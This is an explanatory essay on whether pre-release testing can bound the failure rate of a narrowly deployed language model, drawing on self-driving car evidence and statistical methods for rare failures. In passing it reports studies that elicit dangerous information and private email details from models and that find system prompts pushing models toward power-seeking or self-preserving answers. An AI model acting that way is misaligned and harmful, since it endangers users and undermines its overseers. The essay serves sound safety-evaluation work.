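# Can testing before release cover the inputs of a narrowly deployed language model?

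## What driving tests prove, and what a scoped language-model deployment is

Pre-release testing means running a system on chosen inputs before it goes into use, to judge how it will behave on the inputs it meets afterwards. This works well for an airbag, because engineers can list the temperatures and impacts that matter and recreate them in a laboratory. A self-driving car is harder to test because it meets street scenes that no engineer has listed. A customer-service program built on a large language model (software that takes in text and produces text, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) is also harder, because people can type whatever they choose. In both cases, developers first narrow the system's job and then test it within those limits. Driving has by far the longer record, so it is the natural comparison, though that record proves less than people often assume and most of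 the proof arrived late.

### The operational design domain

Developers of self-driving cars state the conditions under which a car should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations list the usual ones: geographic area, road type, speed range, weather, and day or night.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission, describes the operating domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. The domain covers every type of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, every hour, and all rain and fog, within two mapped areas in the north and south of the state. The only weather it excludes for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the roadway.

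One of these taxis is within its domain even when it is behind a double-parked lorry in San Francisco at three in the morning, in thick fog. If the street is icy or the car goes past the edge of the map, it is outside the domain and must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over somewhere safe. The domain determines where and when the car may drive, and therefore which human drivers make a fair comparison and which situations the tests have to include. It doesn't determine what will happen on the road, where a child may still run out from behind the lorry.

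### Zero failures in n trials

How much driving inside the domain would show that the car is safe? Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a failure, and no mile has any bearing on the next. The chance of one clean mile is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now suppose *n* miles have in fact passed without a failure. A large *p* would make such a run unlikely, and by the usual convention statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce it less than one time in twenty. The borderline value solves

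(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the highest failure rate compatible with the clean run at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This means a hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use in their mix of easy and hard cases, the system stays the same throughout, and somebody notices every failure. Test-driving on public roads meets the first condition with almost no extra effort, at least for the roads it uses, because the trials are themselves real driving.

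*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula to human driving. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

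That is the cheapest claim available. Anyone who wants to know the death rate to within 20% has to observe about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those take 8.8 billion miles to occur. Showing that a car is better than people costs more again. Kalra and Paddock worked out the same sums for injuries and for crashes of any kind, using the reported human rates:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
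|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if the car is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The hundred-car fleet would need about 500 years to drive the distance in that row's first entry. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulation and other methods added.

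### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years later, Waymo has driven those miles. It announced on September 24, 2026 that its analysis now covered more than 270 million driverless miles. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo's safety page puts the distance at 271.3 million miles through June 2026, across five metropolitan areas, and the difference at 55 serious crashes. If 55 crashes are a 95% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to be due to chance.

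The company calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided an outside check using the same federal reports. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Driverless-car companies must report scrapes that human drivers never mention, so the researchers read through the crash narratives by hand and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

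The average combines cities with quite different results. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars' overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little. The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) noted, so the cars could beat it and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

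Waymo's record has two further limits that matter for any comparison with software tests. First, Waymo's approved domain in California includes freeways, but its published record counts only surface streets because its cars have driven too little on freeways to support a comparison. Second, the 271 million miles pool every software release that the company has put on the road without a driver, so they are evidence about how Waymo builds and checks its cars, and less directly about the current release.

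Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but they do not show that Waymo has nearly met RAND's test, because RAND's figure assumes that nobody died and Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category. The company says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its "serious injury or worse" group includes fatal crashes, so the record constrains their rate slightly. If none of the three or so crashes in that group was fatal, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate. If all three were fatal, the bound is about 2.9. The comparison is rough, because RAND counted people killed on all American roads and Waymo counts crashes on city streets. In either case, the data cannot yet show that these cars kill people less often than human drivers do, though that may well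 be true, given how steeply serious injuries have fallen. Waymo's more direct evidence comes from simulation. When its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Most of the evidence came after release

Waymo had driven almost none of these miles when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving in that area, of which 65,000 were driverless and nearly all the rest had a trained operator at the wheel. VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* gives a total across all its cities of 20 million miles on public roads, 74,000 of them driverless, along with tens of billions in simulation.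 By the 3/*n* rule, 65,000 miles without a death would be consistent with a rate as high as some 4,600 deaths per 100 million miles, about four thousand times the human rate. Even 20 million miles without a death would be consistent with a rate as high as 15, and for most of those miles a person was ready to prevent a crash. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) records that the company reached its first million driverless miles only in early 2023, when it was already carrying passengers around the clock.

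So driving never met the standard of proof before release either. In 2020 Waymo had a prediction, and any proof accumulated later, in service. Writing for Waymo in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain that estimates from simulation, closed tracks and public roads come first, and that observations after deployment eventually confirm them. Their twelve criteria for approving a release range from predicted collision rates to cybersecurity and the handling of known bugs. Some of the vocabulary comes from ISO 21448 (SOTIF), the automotive standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. No single criterion is enough for approval, and the paper gives no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be.

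Approval under this scheme covers how to release as well as whether to. Waymo can cap the fleet's mileage, divide it among cities, exclude dense fog for now, and send new software to part of the fleet first. If the true crash rate is higher than predicted, a mileage cap reduces the number of people hurt before anyone finds out.

Regulators accept far fewer test miles than RAND's figure. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Those 100,000 miles, even if perfect, are too few to show that a car has as few reported crashes as a human driver, which would take 1.6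 million. The mileage screens out plainly incompetent systems, and the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies that test automated driving, found that participants knew how to produce more evidence but had no generally effective way to decide when it was enough.

### A scoped deployment: the refund assistant

A scoped deployment is a general-purpose language model limited to one narrow job by its instructions, tools and permissions. For example, an airline that wants a program to handle refunds will rarely train a language model for that purpose. Instead, it rents a general-purpose model, which may also be debugging code for a bank and drafting essays for students, and limits it to handling refunds.

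The instructions are perhaps a few pages of ordinary prose that the airline's software places before every conversation. They describe the job, set out the fare rules and tell the model to decline other subjects. The model receives them as text, in the same stream as the customer's words. They make the wanted behaviour much more likely but do not guarantee it.

Tools let the model affect something beyond the chat window. The model can only produce text, so the airline defines a few requests that it may write in a fixed format. Ordinary software detects these requests, carries them out and returns the results as text. Permissions are limits in that software on which records it will open and how much money it will pay, and they apply regardless of what the model writes.

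Suppose a refund assistant reads customers' messages, looks up bookings, pays refunds of up to $500 and handles one million conversations a year. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight, gives her booking code and asks for her money back. The software sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and her message. The model writes a request to look up the code. The software fetches the record, which shows a cancelled flight and a fare of $312, and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes a request to refund $312. The payment system checks that the amount is within the limit and pays it, and the model writes a reply. Developers use the word "agent" for a program that takes several steps like this and chooses each one based on the last result.

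The airline has to be able to define and count failures. A failure might be giving a refund to someone who isn't entitled to one, refusing someone who is, revealing another passenger's details, or inventing a baggage rule. The failure rate is then the share of conversations that end in a failure, just as a car's failure rate is the number of failures per mile.

The $500 limit resembles the edge of Waymo's map, because ordinary software enforces it every time. The instruction to discuss only refunds is a weaker limit. The text box that accepts a booking code will also accept a poem, a legal threat in Portuguese or a question about heart medication, and the model's training lets it produce a plausible reply to each. A car's cameras never record the same scene twice either, but the car can often detect ice and pull over, whereas a message outside the assistant's job may look much like one within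 it. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to write operational design domains for AI systems.

### Three senses of coverage

The deployed assistant's input space is everything it could receive: the customer's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, the booking record, and any document the software pulls in. People who say that the tests "cover" this space may mean any of three things, and much disagreement about testing comes from people switching between them.

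Coverage can mean testing **every input**. Nobody tests a car this way, but it is practical for some software components. The payment system accepts whole cents up to $500.00, so a script can try all 50,000 valid amounts in a morning. Testing every possible message is not feasible. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of only a thousand can form 10^60 sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10^36 would remain.

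It can also mean **every kind of input**. The tester divides the space into categories and tries examples from each. Eight reasons for a refund, five types of fare, four languages and three states of a booking make 480 combinations, which is a manageable number to test. Waymo does something similar on a larger scale. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers draw up a set of concrete traffic scenarios for a given domain, run the candidate software through each in simulation, and score it on collisions and serious injuries. They also record how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) likewise treats the coverage of the domain by test scenarios as information that a safety case needs. This method finds problems in situations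 too rare to come up by chance. But it misses any kind of input that nobody thought to list, and a few passes within a kind reveal little about the many other ways of phrasing the same complaint. Testers also can't calculate a failure rate from the results unless they know how often each kind occurs.

The remaining sense is a **random sample**, which RAND's arithmetic uses. The tester draws conversations at random from the traffic the assistant will face and counts the failures, without having to list the possible inputs. If 3,000 conversations pass without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. That still allows 1,000 bad conversations a year. The bound also covers only the overall failure rate, not the rate for each kind of conversation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a relative asking for the money after a passenger has died. The airline will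 see about a hundred of these a year, but a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, so the assistant could mishandle every one of them and still pass. The bound also applies only to the traffic that supplied the sample, and an assistant that has not yet launched has no traffic of its own.

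## The view that sampled tests can support a bounded claim

If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly sampled tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A pollster who questions a thousand voters likewise gets about the same margin of error in Iceland as in the United States. A random sample of 3,000 conversations gives an airline as much information about its refund assistant's failure rate whether customers could send a thousand different messages or 10^60. The size of the input space is therefore no objection to sampling. On this view, coverage means random sampling, and the tests support a bounded claim that the system's failure rate is at most a given value, with a given level of confidence.

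Software engineers reasoned like this long before language models existed, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that their method carries over. It starts from the operational profile, which is a description of what requests arrive and how often. The failure rate is then a weighted sum over every possible input *x*:

failure rate = Σ (share of use that is *x*) × (chance of failing on *x*).

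Nearly all of the 10^60 word sequences have a share of practically zero, so they add almost nothing to the sum, however badly the assistant would handle them. The sum also depends on the customers. Two airlines could run identical software and see different failure rates if one's passengers mostly ask about cancelled flights and the other's mostly dispute fare rules.

A count of known faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a tester who finds two hundred strange messages that confuse the refund assistant has shown that it has many faults, but not that customers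 will often run into them.

Hunting for faults is still worthwhile, and Zhao compares it to driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to the hard manoeuvres. Testing for acceptance is more like the driving examination. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester knows how common each kind of input is and weights the results to match. For example, one conversation in 10,000 comes from a relative after a passenger has died. A random sample would probably miss these cases, but the airline could write 300 of them. If the assistant mishandled 30, the airline could multiply that 10% failure rate by the 1 in 10,000 share and by its yearly number of conversations, and estimate that these cases add about ten failures a year.

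### From a specification to an interval

A bounded claim has to be precise enough to test. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a "probabilistic specification", a claim that the chance of an acceptable reply is at least some figure, such as 0.99, over a stated distribution of inputs. The airline might claim that the chance of a correct outcome is at least 0.99 over next year's refund conversations. This allows for individual failures, because Chaudhary and colleagues think any input space this large will contain some.

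Lumos is a programming language for writing these specifications. The tester describes the inputs as a graph of weighted nodes, each holding a piece of a scenario. For the airline, the nodes might be reasons for a refund, types of fare and languages. The program picks connected nodes at random according to their weights, fits them into a sentence template, sends the result to the model and records whether the reply was acceptable. It repeats this as many times as the tester chooses. The runs must be independent, so the judge and any other outside tools must stay the same throughout and keep no memory of earlier runs.

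The program turns the count of failures into a range with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method that two statisticians published in 1934. Suppose a tester finds *k* failures in *n* tests. The upper end of the range is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would turn up only 5% of the time. Any higher rate would make the result too lucky to believe. With no failures this is the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule, but it also works when some tests fail. For the refund assistant, with its million conversations a year, it gives:

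| Tests | Failures found | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 0.0026% | 26 |

Testers who also want a lower bound on the failure rate usually split the 5% chance of error between the two bounds, which raises the upper bound for 3,000 tests without a failure from 0.10% to 0.12%. The lower bound is useful when a system fails often. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email details under prompts designed to extract them. Qwen-VL, a model that also reads images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain.

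Running 300 tests without a failure is enough for the 0.99 specification, but would still allow up to 10,000 failures a year. Supporting a failure-rate ceiling of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, or nearly four months' worth of the airline's real traffic. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) prefer to state reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. The assistant handles about 2,740 conversations a day, so its chance of a day without failure would be 6% at a failure rate of 0.1%, and 97% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

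Running even the larger number of tests, 300,000, is much less demanding than road testing, because a computer can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. If each one cost ten cents to run and check, the total would be $30,000, which a company that pays out refunds all day can afford.

Certifying that an error rate is below a limit also takes more tests when the true rate is close to that limit. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model could answer a question or pass it to a person, and Shen used 200 questions from each set to try to certify that the model's error rate on the questions it answered was below a limit. With the limit at 20%, three of the 22 pairings of model and question set could be certified. At 10% none could, although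 the best model got only about 8% of one set's remaining questions wrong. Sixteen errors in 200 is 8%, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of about 12%, so a sample of 200 can be too small to certify a model whose true error rate is below 10%.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are serious enough that ten a year is too many. Measuring the rate of such failures is even harder than putting an upper bound on it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that plain sampling needs about ten million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. Several groups have therefore looked for information that a simple count of passes and failures leaves out.

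One source of it is the randomness in the model's own replies. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same message may get a good reply ninety-nine times and a bad one the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of bad replies to one fixed query its elicitation probability. Two queries can both pass a test when one would fail one time in fifty and the other one time in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure that difference and use it to forecast what a much larger number of queries will bring. To go from 900 test queries to 90,000 in use, the method runs as follows:

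1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each of the 900 queries.
2. Keep the ten highest. The highest of all stands for the one-in-900 query, the next for two in 900, and so on.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at the top of the range the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. This is the behaviour of a Gumbel distribution, so the paper calls its approach the Gumbel-tail method.
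4. Fit that line to the ten points, extend it to a share of one in 90,000, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

Some made-up numbers show what the line implies. Suppose the one-in-90 query gets a bad reply with probability 10^−6 and the one-in-900 query with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line stays straight, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The one-in-9,000 query would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the one-in-90,000 query about once in 60. An airline that had tested 900 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

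Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, made forecasts from small subsets and compared the forecasts with results from the remaining queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular bad answer instead of sampling whole replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

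Across all the sizes tried, the forecasts were less accurate. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 powers of ten, which is a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a hundredfold or more on average. The average error fell by 0.68 powers of ten when the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the most worrying, because a developer who relies on one will release a system that is worse than predicted.

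A second experiment by Jones and colleagues came closer to a scoped deployment. They gave the model 100,000 different sets of instructions, which made it an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, and looked for instructions that made it favour power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 in probability on average. The paper acknowledges that such questions are very different from live conversations, and it lists uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. A forecast without an uncertainty estimate may well be more informative than a ceiling of 0.1%, but it is not a bounded claim, because nobody can say with 95% confidence that the true figure lies below it.

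### Making the failures more common

Importance sampling is an older and better established method that makes a rare event happen more often, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a model's replies. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model, which they make more likely to misbehave by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it writes. They then weight each bad reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's probability of writing it.

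Suppose the original model would write a certain bad reply once in 10,000 tries and the copy writes it once in ten. A thousand samples from the copy contain about a hundred of these replies. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, because the original is a thousand times less likely to write it. The total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 samples, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate for the original. This estimate is based on about a hundred observed failures, whereas a thousand samples from the original would probably have contained none.

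Angell and colleagues showed that checking only a model's most likely reply can miss harmful ones. They put 313 requests for dangerous information to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when the model answered each one 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched the rates from brute-force sampling with ten to twenty times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

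Later work estimates rarer failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered copy of the model instead of steering it, and checked their estimates on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group in their most easily verified setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, though the largest model they tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a copy, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards half-finished replies that seem to be heading for the failure. Wang and colleagues split a rare failure into a chain of likelier steps, each common enough to measure. For example, five steps with a one-in-ten chance each multiply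 to 1 in 100,000. They also estimate the failure rate for a whole population of users, a small fraction of them hostile, while the other papers estimate it for a single fixed prompt.

All of these methods can underestimate the failure rate. Yang and colleagues explain that importance sampling does so when the altered copy of the model rarely produces some type of failure that the original does produce. A normal-sized sample will then contain no failures of that type, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their estimate can rise above the true rate, but not on how far it can fall below it. Steering a model, retraining it or reading its internal state also requires access to its weights, so an airline that rents a model over the internet would have to ask the developer to do the work.

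In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that such estimates carry no guarantee, and they offer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. Their method searches the tree of possible replies, which branches at each word. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the branches along a path gives the probability of that reply. The search uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches lead to harm, explores those first, and adds the probability of each harmful reply it finds to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it counts only the harmful replies that the search has found. If the search guesses poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid.

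In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received the request for dangerous information, with a budget of about a thousand generated tokens, or word fragments. Plain sampling found nothing harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million. This lower bound can refute a claim of perfect safety, and the search also gives the developer harmful replies to train against. But the search can't support a release, which needs an upper bound, and it covers only one prompt at a time. For an upper bound with a stated confidence, the airline still needs plain sampling and 300,000 tests without a failure.

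### When the judge makes mistakes

No airline will pay people to read 300,000 test conversations. A second language model usually decides which ones failed, and its mistakes go straight into the result. Say that this automated judge flags 1% of the test conversations. Say also that it flags 80% of the real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99.5% of the acceptable conversations (its specificity). The flags are then a mixture of failures it caught and good conversations it wrongly marked:

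observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.005 / 0.795 ≈ 0.63%.

A set of 100,000 conversations would include about 629 real failures. The judge would catch 503 of them and miss 126. It would also flag 497 conversations with no failure, so about half of its flags would be false alarms.

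Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They also show that the direction of the raw figure's error depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below about 2.4%, which makes a good assistant look worse than it is, and too low when the true rate is above that, which makes a bad one look better.

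The correction is only as accurate as the two numbers that go into it. If the specificity were 99.0% instead of 99.5%, the same 1% of flags would imply no real failures. At 99.7% it would imply 0.88%. To estimate the specificity, people have to label conversations by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an idea of the scale on which researchers do this. Its judge, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers as similar or different, and it wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that people had labelled as different. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, a range that is tolerable for measuring something common but far too wide for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%.

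Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Running more tests narrows the interval, but the part that comes from the hand-labelled set stays until somebody labels more examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than one, the correction's denominator approaches zero and the corrected figure can become very unstable. It also warns that reusing a judge's measured error rates on a new model assumes that those rates are the same for both models.

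For very rare failures, the airline would do better to have people check the flags. In 300,000 clean conversations, a judge with a specificity of 99.5% raises about 1,500 false alarms, which a small team could read in a few weeks. If none turned out to be a real failure, the ceiling would be 3 / (0.8 × 300,000), or 1.25 in 100,000, because the judge would have caught only 80% of any failures that occurred. Reviewing flags removes false alarms but not misses, so the ceiling still depends on an accurate estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity takes many real failures, and a good assistant produces few. The airline can collect or write some on purpose, since the correction still works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the tests. But those will be failures that somebody knew to look for. If the judge always misses politely invented baggage rules and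 the labelled set contains none, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

### The assumption about future inputs

Zhao's conditions for reading a failure count as a bound are the ones behind the 3/*n* rule, and the airline can do something about most of them. It can check the judge by hand, freeze the software, and keep the tests independent by starting each conversation afresh, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also require. It could also treat a whole conversation as one test, though that raises other problems. But it is easy to lose independence by accident. If the airline made its 3,000 tests by rewording 100 basic scenarios thirty times each, and the assistant's success depended only on the scenario, it would effectively have run 100 tests, and the ceiling would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

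Matching test inputs to later use is harder, and no calculation on the test results can confirm the match. Shen's certificates hold only if later questions come from the same source as the first 200. Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and later inputs have the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, and hope that for many risks the future will resemble the past.

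The ceiling may not hold if the inputs change after the sample is drawn. Suppose the airline draws 3,000 conversations from last year's records, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. Then a strike grounds a partner airline, and for a while one message in a hundred is about tickets the two companies sold jointly. The sample contained no such messages. If the assistant gets half of them wrong, its failure rate during that period is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% ceiling, even though the airline calculated that ceiling correctly from its sample.

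## The view that no test set can stand for open text

When the strike at the partner airline changed what customers wrote about, the refund assistant exceeded the ceiling that the airline had correctly calculated. Supporters of sampling would draw a new sample and calculate again. Sceptics expect open text to keep producing such surprises, because no set of test messages can represent everything that people might type. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, wrote that rigorous testing of large language models "seems almost impossible". Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a way of proving that a design meets its specification, and judges testing by that standard. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, adds that a benchmark measures performance on the cases it contains and cannot show that they cover the far larger space of possible queries.

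Sceptics argue that there are too many possible texts to test, serious failures are rare, there is no agreed right answer, and the model doing the narrow job is a general one.

### Size without smoothness

Language models read text as tokens, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. A 50-token message, which is two or three sentences, has 100,000^50 = 10^250 possible forms. A computer that had run a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^30. With the same vocabulary, a 128-token reply, the limit that Nazeri and colleagues set in their experiments, has 10^640 possible forms.

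The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself distinguish text from driving, though. A black-and-white camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can record about 10^2,400,000 different images, far more than the number of possible messages. Physics helps people who test cars by limiting how one scene can turn into another. A child 30 metres ahead can't be 10 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, and stopping distance rises steadily with speed. If a car stops in time for a child at 20 metres and at 30, engineers have some reason to expect it to stop for one at 25, so a single test can stand for a range of neighbouring scenes.

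Text has no such neighbourhoods. "My flight was cancelled" and "my flight was not cancelled" differ by one word but require opposite decisions. Two messages with no words in common can also express the same request, and there is no guarantee that a model will treat messages with the same meaning alike. Experiments on rewording can measure how often it fails to.

The argument is older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made it about software in general in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They explained that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress is too great. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the expected traffic and then trust it with ordinary traffic. But the refund assistant may correctly resolve a furious, misspelt dispute about a four-leg journey and still mishandle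 a plain cancellation.

Sifakis reports the same problem with AI driving software, which in simulation can get through a complex junction and then fail in a simpler scene. Physical conditions on the road vary smoothly, but that doesn't guarantee that the software's behaviour does too. Waymo's road record is still good evidence, because it is based on crashes over real miles and doesn't depend on the car behaving similarly in similar scenes.

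The same is true of text. Even if the refund assistant treated similar messages very differently, 3,000 random conversations without a failure would still set the same upper limit on its failure rate. Sifakis also requires of any testing method that two equally thorough test sets should give similar scores. Random samples meet this requirement because two samples of 3,000 conversations from the same traffic will rarely differ in score by more than a known margin.

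The airline has to assume smoothness when it makes claims about kinds of message it hasn't sampled. If it tested only in English and Spanish, it can make a claim about Portuguese only by assuming that the language makes no difference. Relying on one passed test for each of the 480 combinations of refund reason, fare, language and booking state requires a smaller assumption of the same kind, that other messages in each combination would also pass.

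*STELLAR* (2026) accepts part of the sceptics' argument, that it is infeasible to build a dataset covering every possible case. The testing tool it describes instead breaks language down into features of style, content and perturbation, and uses an evolutionary search to find combinations that make an application fail. This is a good way to find faults, but if the search found none, the airline would still need the smoothness assumption to conclude anything about the messages that the tool never generated.

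Testers of conventional software can also measure thoroughness by recording what share of the program's lines and branches their tests have run. Sifakis sees no equivalent for a neural network, since tests could activate every neuron without covering the situations that matter. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) likewise finds that line and branch counts miss the range of meanings an application has to handle. It calls the input space "open and semantically unbounded", and lists typos, dialect, emotional language and unstated assumptions among the reasons full coverage is impractical. This is a serious objection to any claim to have tested every kind of input.

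### The arithmetic of rare failures

A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A single system that exactly met the requirement would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first failure. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 342,000 years of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement.

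In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a stricter case at NASA, in which the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. At that rate, the expected time to see one failure is 1.14 million years when testing one system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel.

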